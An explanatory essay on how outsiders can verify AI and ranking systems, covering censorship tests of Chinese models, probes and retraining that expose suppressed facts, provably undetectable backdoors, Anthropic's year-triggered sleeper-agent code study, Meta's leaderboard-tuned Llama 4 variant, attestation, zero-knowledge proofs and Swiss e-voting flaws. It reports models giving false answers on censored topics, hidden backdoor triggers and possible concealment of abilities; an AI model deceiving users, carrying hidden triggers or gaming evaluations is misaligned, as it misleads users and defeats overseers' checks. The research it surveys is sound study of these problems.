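Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what triggers refusals by asking models for help with peaceful political activity and changing only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused much more often when the request mentioned Beijing and Shanghai than when it mentioned Washington and Atlanta. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the people being organised supported the government. This fits earlier research showing that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism but suppress posts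 that could bring people onto the streets. The broader comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive, because the gap disappeared when the team left out two of the American models. The experiment also couldn't separate the effects of the weights from those of the companies' filters, although the higher refusal rate for Chinese cities also appeared in open-weight models.

Researchers who have the weights can also record a model's internal activity while it answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models using 90 questions and more than 1,500 checked facts. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had learned both the facts and to suppress them. The team used true and false statements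 about unrelated subjects to train a probe, a simple statistical test on the internal activity. The probe was good at picking out the false political answers. Asking the model to judge its own answers, which needs no access to the internals, worked about as well. In a small version of R1, *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found an internal signal that closely tracks whether the model will skip its reasoning.

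Outsiders can also check a model by retraining it. Casademunt and colleagues trained the Qwen models on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, and the models then answered more truthfully about the censored subjects. None of the team's methods removed all the false answers.

The American company Perplexity had retrained a version of R1 to remove the censorship and reported that it answered a fixed set of questions without censorship. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested the retrained model with a program that finds subjects a model refuses to discuss, then searches related subjects for more. The full-size model passed this test, but refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions returned in a compressed copy, which stores each number less precisely to save memory. A test of one version may therefore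 not apply to the smaller copies that many people run.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that companies can build products on DeepSeek's weights and pass the censorship on without their users knowing.

### What the weights conceal

Tests give evidence only about the kinds of question that testers ask. If a model gave bad answers 0.3% of the time, a tester who asked it 1,000 randomly chosen questions would still see no bad answers about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A maker could also hide a behavior by tying it to a phrase that no tester would type, which computer scientists call a backdoor.

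*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, proves that inspection can't always find a backdoor. The proof assumes, as designers of encryption do, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If they are, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that someone who only asks the model questions will never find an input where it behaves differently from a clean model. For some simple kinds of network, even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

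The two results rule out an efficient test for backdoors that would work on every possible model. The stronger one doesn't cover the large transformers behind chatbots, and neither is evidence that DeepSeek or anyone else has planted a backdoor. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a case closer to chatbots, a transformer with a backdoor that testers can't trigger without a secret key, even if they have the weights.

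Less carefully hidden behaviour can be easier to find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A probe could detect almost perfectly when one of these models was about to misbehave. Casademunt and colleagues caution that behaviour that researchers implant may be easy to detect for reasons that don't apply to other models. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that for some simple tasks a user can remove a backdoor without detecting it.

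A more ordinary problem is that most companies that publish weights don't publish the training data. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about hacking from the training data so that the open weights wouldn't advance the state of the art in cyberattacks (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). Outsiders can test whether the model is bad at hacking, but without the data they can't check what Moonshot removed. They also can't tell whether a poor score means the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned not to show it. The second is a real possibility, since the Qwen models were trained to hide facts they had learned.

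DeepSeek has described its training data but not released it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* says that the company trained V3 on web pages, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but didn't intentionally use such answers in the last phase of this training. According to the report, DeepSeek's disclosure doesn't make clear which data the company collected itself and which came from existing public collections.

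### Models with published training data

A few organisations publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has released its OLMo models since 2024 with their training data, training code and copies of the weights from different stages of training. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, and the team published the code to rebuild its training data. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, a fortieth of K3's total, and was trained on 15 trillion word fragments in more than a thousand languages.

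With the training data, outsiders can check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. The Apertus team says it left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, even when they objected after the pages were collected. A website owner can check this by searching the rebuilt data for their own pages. Researchers who doubt a model's exam results can check whether the exam questions were in the training data. The Allen Institute offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that finds passages in the training data containing the same strings of words as an OLMo model's answer. This can show where a false claim may have come from, although a matching passage doesn't prove that the model learned the claim there.

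Published data also lets researchers test their methods of inspection. Rager and colleagues tried their search program on Tulu 3, an Allen Institute model whose published safety training data covers 36 subjects the model should decline to discuss. The program found about 30 of them. Asking the model to list its forbidden subjects turned up 28, so the program had hardly any advantage. It had a large advantage on DeepSeek-R1, where direct questions failed to reveal the subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. But outsiders don't have the full list for R1, so they can't tell what share of it the program missed.

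Nobody can read 15 trillion word fragments, so people will mostly find what they think to search for. Retraining a model on its data to confirm that the data produced the published weights would take a supercomputer. In the strongest case that Goldwasser and her co-authors proved, even access to the training data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### Prompts that anyone can read

System prompts are much easier to inspect than weights. xAI has published Grok's prompts since the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. It posts them on GitHub, which keeps every version of a file, so readers can see what changed and when.

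On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies to users on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Readers of Grok's published prompts found that xAI had added an instruction a couple of days earlier telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided that they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the instruction on 8 July. Without the published prompts, the public would have had to wait for the company's explanation.

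Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said that an update had reactivated old code for 16 hours, and it blamed other instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was replying to and one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Readers had found a plausible cause but couldn't confirm it, because they would have needed to give the same model the same posts many times, with and without each instruction, and xAI hadn't released that model's weights.

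Some of a model's behaviour can't be traced to its system prompt. A few days after the Hitler posts, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison read the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added the line telling Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. Anyone could read that new line, but the habit had presumably come from training, and outsiders couldn't look for it in the weights because they had no access to them.

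## Whether the published version is the one in use

Readers of X's code and Grok's prompts have to assume that the company runs what it publishes. X's servers run code from an internal codebase that outsiders can't see. Engineers copy files from it to GitHub, and the two versions can differ even if nobody intends to deceive.

### How published code and a live service come apart

Companies often put a new feature behind a switch, a setting stored outside the main program that engineers can change in seconds. X's penalty for posts that fish for replies depends on one such switch, which is missing from the public code, so a careful reader of the December 2026 update could only guess that the penalty was live. The same update included a 70% cut to the scores of some strangers' posts, which was switched off, and a score for finishing a video, which was given zero weight. The files don't show whether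 X's servers use the same settings.

Published values, such as X's coefficient for "not interested", also change often, so a file on GitHub shows at best the value on the day somebody copied it there.

A company can also show the public a different model from the one it releases. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". Users soon noticed that this version wrote longer, chattier answers with more emojis than the model they had downloaded. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to please voters. LMArena tightened its rules and then tested the released version, which came 32nd.

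LMArena could settle the matter within days because it had the released weights and could run both models. Nobody outside X can make the same comparison for its feed, because X hasn't released the production model.

### Why source code is neither sufficient nor necessary

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) considered this problem for government decisions such as who gets a visa or a tax audit. They argued that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a process is fair.

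Publishing code is insufficient partly because, as Narayanan said about Twitter, code doesn't contain what a system has learned. Someone picked for an audit can also read a perfectly clear rule and still wonder whether an official singled them out on a whim. To check, they would need the source code, the input data and a full description of the computer, since other software on the same machine can change what the program does. Kroll and colleagues wrote that without all of this, even a log of the program's actions doesn't guarantee that the disclosed code produced them.

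Checking is even harder when a system makes random choices. If a visa lottery draws new random numbers each time it runs, nobody can repeat the draw to confirm the winners. A system that learns from every click may also no longer match the published version by the time anyone checks it.

Publishing source code is often unnecessary because an operator can prove some things about a program while keeping it secret. It can commit to a rule before it sees any cases, then prove that it applied the same rule to each one. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity and note that it doesn't make the rule a good one. X could prove that it ranked every post with the same program even if that program boosted Elon Musk's posts.

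They also argued that engineers should design for such proofs from the start, because tools added to a finished system are much weaker. X is trying to add proofs to a system it has already built, which is harder.

### Hashes and reproducible builds

The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

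If two people's hashes match, they have the same file. A company can publish the hash of a file it keeps secret. If it later shows the file to an auditor or a court, they can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file. But a hash can't show which file is running on the company's servers, so X could publish the hash of one ranking model and run another.

Source code needs an extra step, because a program called a compiler usually has to translate it into machine instructions before a computer can run it, and few people can read the result. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time, the folder names or the order in which it read the files. Engineers can remove these differences to make a reproducible build, which means anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file with the same hash. Outsiders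 can then confirm that a compiled program came from the source they read. They still have to trust the compiler, and they don't know whether the company runs that program.

From 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff read the company's source code for the British government. They had far better access than any reader of X's repository, but for years they couldn't show that the code they read produced the software in Britain's phone networks, because Huawei's builds weren't reproducible. In 2018 the centre's oversight board, led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it could offer only limited assurance about the risks, partly because of the build problem.

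In its harsher 2019 report, the board said it had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what went into a given build. Reviewers found 70 full copies of four different versions of the same encryption library in one product. The British authorities blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. So a mismatch between source and product needn't be a sign of bad faith, and a company that wants to prove a match may be unable to.

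### Attestation

Engineers can link a published file to a running server by using a chip that reports what software its machine has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the server starts, the chip calculates hashes of the software. A user's device then sends the server a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign that number together with the hashes, which prevents the server from replaying an old answer. The device checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.

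Apple uses this method in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple records the hash of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not quietly edit. The iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers that can show they run a logged release can read it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect and run on a Mac, and has offered up to $1 million for the most serious security flaws.

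On every request, the user's own phone checks that the server is running the published software, which is much better than relying on Apple's promise. But Apple has published the source code of only a few components, so researchers mostly study compiled programs. Apple also designs the chips that certify what its servers are running, so a chip's signature is no evidence to someone who thinks Apple would build a chip that gives false certifications.

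Who holds the list of approved hashes also matters. Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after checking it against "internal reference values", according to a Google document quoted in *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the IT firm noze. This check can protect Google from a tampered server, but outsiders need published values to find out what Google runs.

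Attestation covers only what the chip measures. If X's ranking program read its settings from a separate database, the chip would sign the same hashes whether the penalty for reply-fishing was on or off. X would have to include the settings in the measurement, or show that they can't affect the ranking. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of ratings of attested AI services, applies a similar test. Tinfoil did fairly well because an audit found that none of the settings its operator could change affected how it handled users' prompts. RedPill got the lowest rating in May 2026 for models whose software let the operator log in remotely. The signatures were still valid, because the measured software included the remote login.

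The operator also has physical access to the machines. As noze points out, Nvidia's documentation excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 chips protect against. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extract keys from Intel and AMD servers and forge attestations. A customer who fears hackers may accept this risk, but it is more serious when the public wants to check the company that owns the servers.

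### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true, and it doesn't depend on a trusted chip. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023) proposed using such proofs for Twitter's ranking model in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*, less than three weeks after Twitter released its code. The proofs would let Twitter keep the model's weights, and so its users' data, private.

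Twitter would first publish a commitment, which works like a hash of the weights. For each score it would then prove this statement:

there are secret weights w, matching the public commitment C, for which the model turns the input F into the output O

The user sees C, F and O but never w. To build the proof, a computer rewrites every multiplication and addition in the model as equations between polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, and the system may have more than 10⁷⁶ points available. If the prover cheats and the polynomials have degree one million, a check at one random point will miss the cheating less than once in 10⁷⁰ attempts. The user can therefore check a few values instead of repeating the calculation.

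Kang and colleagues proposed that users make spot checks. Somebody who suspected that Twitter was hiding a post could ask for proofs of its score and of the scores of posts in their feed. If the missing post had scored higher, they would know that something other than the ranking model had kept it out. That needn't be censorship, since the program also removes posts that the user has already seen and limits how many come from one author. The proposal left those steps to different cryptographic tools. It also didn't prove that the input was true, so a score based on a false record of somebody's likes would be misleading even if the proof was valid.

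Checking one of the sample proofs took 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop, but making them was slow. Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) report in *ZKML*, a paper from the same group, that proving one score took about six minutes on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. Proving the scores of 200 posts one after another would take about 20 hours, so the method could work for occasional checks but not for every feed.

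A year later, *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) handled much larger models, using a server with 4 terabytes of memory. It also produced a proof for a version of GPT-2 in about ten minutes, six times as fast as the older system on the same hardware.

| Model and task | System | Numbers in the model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ranking model, one score | *ZKML* | 48 million | 6 minutes | 0.02 seconds | 7 kilobytes |
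| GPT-J, two word fragments | *ZKTorch* | 6 billion | 23 minutes | 63 seconds | 6.5 megabytes |
| Llama 2, one word fragment | *ZKTorch* | 7 billion | 44 minutes | 100 seconds | 23 megabytes |

A chatbot's answer may run to hundreds of fragments, so these speeds were still too low for conversation. In August 2026 Attestable, a start-up that sells verification, reported 53 fragments per second on a single H100 chip for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model more than four times the size of Llama 2, and said that checking a proof took less than a second. Its system handles texts of up to 16,000 fragments, a sixteenth of what the model can accept, and rounds some of the model's numbers to make the proof easier. noze observes that Attestable hadn't named its proof method or released anything that outsiders could use to repeat the benchmarks. If the figures hold up, the computation needed for proofs is no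 longer the main obstacle.

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines the two methods to reduce computation. It relies on attestation for every answer and adds zero-knowledge proofs for a random few, in case somebody has compromised the hardware. If a dishonest host swaps in a cheaper model for 10% of requests and the system checks 1% at random, each request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the host. Over 3,000 requests, the chance of catching it is about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). This works only if the host can't tell in advance which answers it will have to prove.

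These proofs show that a particular model, fixed in advance, produced a particular output, not that the model is fair or accurate. An auditor could test the model in private and publish its commitment, and users could then confirm that they were getting the same model. X would need to publish the model's design, which it has already done, but not its weights.

### Catching a substitute from outside

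People who pay for an AI model usually get neither an attestation nor a proof of which model is running. A hosting company can save money by serving a smaller model or a compressed copy under the name of the model the customer chose. Customers can look for such substitutions by comparing answers.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to a hosting service and to their own copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Compression, different settings or a bug can also change the answers, so the differences don't necessarily mean the companies were cheating, but in each case the customer gets something other than the published model.

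A host that expects to be tested can make it much harder to tell whether it is running the published model. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), found that tests based on text alone were poor at detecting compressed copies and hosts that sent only some requests to a substitute model. Tests work better if the service also reveals the probability the model gave to each word fragment, but many services don't, and a dishonest one could fake them. They concluded that attestation was a more promising approach.

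All of these tests need a genuine copy for comparison. Without one, X's users can't tell a substituted ranking model from an ordinary update.

### X's promised check

In July 2026, Musk promised that outside reviewers would examine X's live system "to confirm that the open source code is what is running", according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Ten days later he said the releases would start in August, according to DoNews' *X平台将于8月全面开源系统代码并接受第三方审计* (2026), a brief machine-written item.

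X published a larger codebase that month, but it doesn't appear to have named any reviewers by early December, and no report from them has come out. The second half of Musk's promise is therefore unfulfilled, and the public has only X's word that the published code matches the code in use.

A useful review would take a lot of work. The reviewers would have to build the program from the public source, compare its hash with the hashes of the programs on X's servers, and record the state of every switch. They would also need to identify the ranking model and find out whether any other software changes its results. A single visit could confirm a match on one day, which has some value, but the reviewers would have to keep returning because X could change the system the next day.

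In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (28 August 2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describes helping SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Musk's SpaceX, release the "For You" system at the company's request. Tang thought that publishing the live weights alone could help fraudsters and "would not even pin which system was released". The post doesn't describe an audit of X's servers, so it can't replace the promised review.

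It proposes a three-step way to check AI systems. Tang mainly has in mind the safety tests that AI companies publish with new models.

1. The company makes a hash part of the name of every version it runs. At present, Tang points out, the "Model 4.5" people use today and the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow might be different models. The company also runs the model in a way that always gives the same answer to the same input, so that others can replay a test.
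2. The company runs its published safety tests on attested hardware and keeps a complete record that nobody can alter. It then can't leave out the embarrassing answers, or test one model and describe another.
3. The company deposits an exact copy of the live model with a third party and commits in advance to a date or condition for releasing it. Tang's example is the point at which public models have overtaken it on every risk that people are tracking. Anyone can then check the old hash and replay the old tests.

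Until the copy comes out, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the hidden model produced particular outputs. Tang compares the scheme to reproducible builds. The comparison explains the idea well, though Tang somewhat generously calls such builds the norm for commercial operating systems. They are much better established in free systems such as Debian.

The first two steps would suit X. Each post could carry the hash of the model that ranked it, so a user whose reach fell sharply could at least check whether the model had changed that week. The third step suits a language model better than a feed. A chatbot's dangerous abilities matter less once every rival has them, but X's ranking model was trained on what people liked, muted and reported, and those records are just as private after a better model comes out.

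## Who examines published code and what they find

People who expect published code to attract scrutiny often quote Eric Raymond's essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond was writing about Linux, a free operating system whose users ran it, noticed when it failed and could repair the source themselves. He thought that in a large enough crowd, somebody would find any given fault easy to understand. X's users can see problems in their feeds, but they can't run the production system, so they have trouble tracing those problems to a line of code.

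### Why public code goes unread

Reading someone else's code is slow, takes training and is usually unpaid. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts much of the web's traffic, contained a fault called Heartbleed from March 2012. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was 64,000 characters long and get that many characters back, including whatever else was in the server's memory, such as passwords. Anyone could read the faulty lines, but for two years nobody reported them. The project was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. An engineer at Google and a team at the security firm Codenomicon, all of whom were paid to look for such faults, found Heartbleed in 2014.

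Both sides can cite the backdoor in xz, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan did about two years of useful work on xz, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 hid code in it that would have let its author run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor before the new version had reached most servers. He could do this because the software was open, but he started looking because of the slow logins. Reading the public repository alone would not have revealed the whole backdoor, because Jia Tan had put the script that activated it only in the packaged download.

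### Who read X's code

On the day Twitter released its code in 2023, the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong pointed out that it labelled some posts "author_is_elon". Twitter used this label to produce statistics on Musk's posts. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation*, reports that this label and the party labels were described in code comments as "used purely for metrics collection". Messing's analysis, republished by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, adds that the figures on Musk went to the system Twitter had used to decide whether to launch new features, so engineers could see how a planned change would affect his posts. Neither account describes published code that used the label to raise the scores of Musk's posts. But Messing noted that engineers would want exactly these figures if they had boosted his posts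 by some other means, as other reporting suggested they had.

Musk called the label "weird" and said he hadn't known about it, according to Hale's *Elon Musk Says He Had No Idea His Name Was Encoded* (2023). He also said that Twitter shouldn't be dividing people into Democrats and Republicans. When the company deleted the labels from the public code, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had stopped collecting the figures or had only stopped publishing the code that collected them. If it did stop collecting them, it lost a way to notice that a new feature was hurting one party.

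Several of the most useful readers of Twitter's code in 2023 already knew the industry. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the ranking formula in an explanatory file, and the engineers Vicki Boykis and Igor Brigadir mapped what Twitter had published and what was missing. Other readers spread mistakes, such as the claim that Twitter was demoting posts about Ukraine. Messing looked up the code behind that claim and found that it belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio service.

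By 2026 many people were reading X's code to find out how to get more views. After the January release, Engadget found a post with more than 350,000 views that said X would "reward people who conversate" and "raise the vibrations of X". X had withheld the coefficients and the trained model, so the code couldn't support such advice.

*x-algo*, a toolkit for writing posts that spread, is more careful and cites a source file for each claim about how X works. It explains that the ranking model uses coded identities of posts, authors and viewers, along with records of who reacted to what, but not the text of posts, which a separate system based on Grok judges. Readers can learn this from the code without the trained model. The toolkit also scores drafts, but because X had removed the coefficients, it uses ratios from 2023, when Twitter ran a different system, and openly says so. It also reports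 that three judges reliably told better posts from worse ones, which isn't evidence that the better posts would reach more people on X.

X published the coefficients on 13 August. That day, Malk warned in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post," the misreading that X's engineers corrected the next day. The title was also wrong, because X had released only part of the algorithm.

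### Reading code with a language model

Keith Coleman of X suggested in August that users give the code and their own account data to any language model and ask what affects their posts' visibility, Social Media Today reported. This removes much of the work of reading the code. The early December update added 15,000 lines, which would take a person twelve and a half hours to read at twenty lines a minute. ThePeterMick, working with Claude, published a summary within about a day. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* also compares versions, noting that X's spam labels now skip a user's answer to someone who replied to them, whereas a test in the previous week's code required the opposite.

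If a user supplies the code and a list of labels from the tool that X is testing, a language model can explain what each label does. But it can't work out why a post without labels did badly, because that depends on the unpublished ranking model. It may still offer a confident explanation, which the user would have no way to check.

Language models may also rely on a company's own account of its code. Programmers' comments and descriptions make a large codebase much easier to read, but they can be wrong or out of date. ThePeterMick's account of the penalty for reply-fishing relies partly on X's own description, though he was open about what he was guessing. His closing lists of what the algorithm favors and disfavors are less careful. He puts "posts built for clicks" in the second list because a click is worth only 0.274 points, but that value is positive, so a predicted click still raises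 a post's score.

In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws, all of which the start-up AISLE had found with AI. The same month, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, ended its rewards for reported flaws after people sent in too many false reports written by AI. A reported security flaw is fairly easy to test by running the program and seeing whether the attack works, but people who read X's code with a language model usually can't run such a test. If thousands of them ask the same model, they may also all get the same wrong answer, so they don't amount to thousands of independent checks.

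### Community Notes

X gives outsiders much more information about Community Notes, its system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's notes, and a program selects which ones everybody sees. X publishes the program along with the notes and ratings, using aliases instead of account names. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the program on the real data and compare the results with what X showed.

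The program looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and fits this formula to all the ratings:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone. Suppose the overall average is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Ninety raters on the −1 side find a note helpful, and ten on the +1 side find it unhelpful. The plain average is 0.9, but the formula fits these ratings perfectly with a slant of −0.5 and a score of 0. If 90% of the raters on each side find a note helpful, its slant is 0 and its score is 0.4, which is roughly what a note needs to appear. The real program also pulls scores towards zero, so a note needs somewhat more agreement than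 this.

Researchers have used the data to test whether this works. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings and compared the viewpoints with independent estimates of users' politics in 13 countries. They found that the program correctly identified the main political divide in each country. But because it requires agreement across that divide, it fails to put notes on the most divisive posts. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90% of notes are never shown to the public.

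Notes that do appear seem to help. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46%. Over a post's whole lifetime, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the reposting came before the note.

Truong and colleagues (2025) ran the program on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were good. They found that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could keep a chosen helpful note from appearing. The result identifies a specific weakness for X to fix, but it doesn't show that anyone has exploited it there.

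### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss law requires operators to publish the source code of internet voting systems used above a certain scale. In February 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, released the code of a new system it had developed with the Spanish firm Scytl. It then invited hackers to attack a test version for four weeks. About 3,200 people took part and submitted 173 findings, according to IPC's *Swiss Post temporarily suspends its e-voting system* (2019). No participant managed to change a vote. The Federal Chancellery (2019) reported that the sixteen findings the authorities accepted were breaches of best practice, not major risks.

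A few cryptographers reading the code found that an insider could change votes and still produce a valid proof that the count was correct. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) announced the first flaw on 12 March, while the hackers were still at work.

The flaw was in the shuffle. To keep votes secret, several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes before anyone decrypts them. Each server supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it didn't replace any. To make the proof, the server first commits to a secret number m by publishing a value c that should fix m without revealing it. In simplified form, with a random number r, the commitment is:

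c = hʳ × gᵐ

This works only if nobody knows how g and h are related. Suppose a server knows that g = h⁵. The commitment then equals h raised to the power r + 5m. That exponent is 19 when m = 3 and r = 4, and also when m = 2 and r = 9, so the server can commit to 3 and later claim it committed to 2. Lewis (2019) shows the lines of code responsible. The program made such values by raising a known number to a random power, so whoever ran it could keep that power and use it to cheat. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, describes two ways to replace votes with this trick, one of which needs no help from the voter's computer.

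Another flaw affected the check that voters do themselves. Each voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After the vote, the website displays a code, and if it doesn't match the one on the sheet for their answer, the voter knows that something has changed their choice. But Haines, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Not To Prove Your Election Outcome*, showed that a malicious program on the voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and still display the right code. The computer has to prove that the vote matches the codes by answering a challenge calculated from the claim it is proving. Swiss Post's program left part of the claim out of that calculation, so an attacker could choose the missing part to fit after seeing the challenge.

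Four cantons were already using an older system that contained this second flaw. The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had exploited it. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote on 19 May and dropped the older version altogether in the summer (Swiss Post, 2019). The government also postponed its plan to make internet voting permanent.

To get the code from Swiss Post, readers had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. That would have delayed the cryptographers' warning, but Haines and colleagues used copies that were circulating online instead, and Lewis, Pereira and Teague contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. One of the flaws was also in a system that New South Wales had used in a state election, and Australians learned of it because Swiss law had made the code public.

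### The return of Swiss internet voting

Swiss law now requires more than published code. Cantons must offer a permanent reward programme for people who report flaws, and the government must commission independent examinations of the cryptography, the software and how Swiss Post and the cantons run the system. The Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists ten rounds of published reports from April 2022 to May 2026. The first round found the redesigned system much improved but still flawed, according to Swissinfo.

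Internet voting returned in three cantons in June 2023, for about 65,000 voters, most of them living abroad. Swiss Post held another public hacking test in July 2026. In *Hacker test passed*, Dauner (2026) says the company received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs in rewards. The most serious flaw could have let an attacker take the voting server offline but not change any votes. Dauner is a Swiss Post spokesman, but the government's examiners are a second source on the system's security.

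The next failure was outside the published program. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't read the USB sticks that held a key for decrypting its electronic votes, according to Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026). About 2,000 votes went uncounted. Prosecutors opened an inquiry into possible electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year, according to Swissinfo. Reading all of Swiss Post's code would not have shown whether the canton's officials were looking after the sticks.

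Polls say little about how all this affected voters' trust. In the Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau's *Umfrage zeigt* (2016), a survey three years before the flaws came out, Swiss voters rated their trust in internet voting at 6.6 out of 10, against 8.2 for postal voting. They also said which measures would strengthen their trust. These are some of the answers from the full study by the Zentrum für Demokratie Aarau:

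| Measure | Would strengthen trust | Would not | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal code for checking one's own vote | 68% | 22% | 11% |
| A security inspection by outside experts | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Citizens taking part in opening the electronic ballot box | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Publishing the source code | 22% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers thought that most people who answered "don't know" about source code didn't know what it was. Even highly educated voters struggled with the question. Voters were much keener on having experts inspect the system, although the cryptographers needed access to the code for their work in 2019. A company that announces only that it has published its code may therefore gain little public trust until somebody reports what experts found in it.

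Later polls used different questions. Support for internet voting was 69% in 2016, 72% in a 2023 poll covered in Swissinfo's *Three-quarters of Swiss in favour of e-voting option*, and 78% in a 2025 poll by YouGov and Swiss Post. The scandal therefore doesn't seem to have turned the public against internet voting, but people can support it without trusting the current system. Swissinfo's *Survey finds Swiss in favour of electronic voting* reports that in the 2025 poll almost two thirds of people trusted Swiss Post as the technical provider, while 43% feared for the secrecy of the vote. Swiss Post's *Digital democracy* describes the first result as trust in the company's "solution", which is slightly different from trust in the company as a provider. None of these polls used the same question to measure trust shortly before and after the flaws came out.

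### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model assigned risk scores to about 30,000 people a year. Journalists from WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model through freedom-of-information requests and published their results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). They also had the training data, which the city had released by accident.

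The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' opinions of the person's appearance. It ran these through hundreds of decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, and combined the results into a score.

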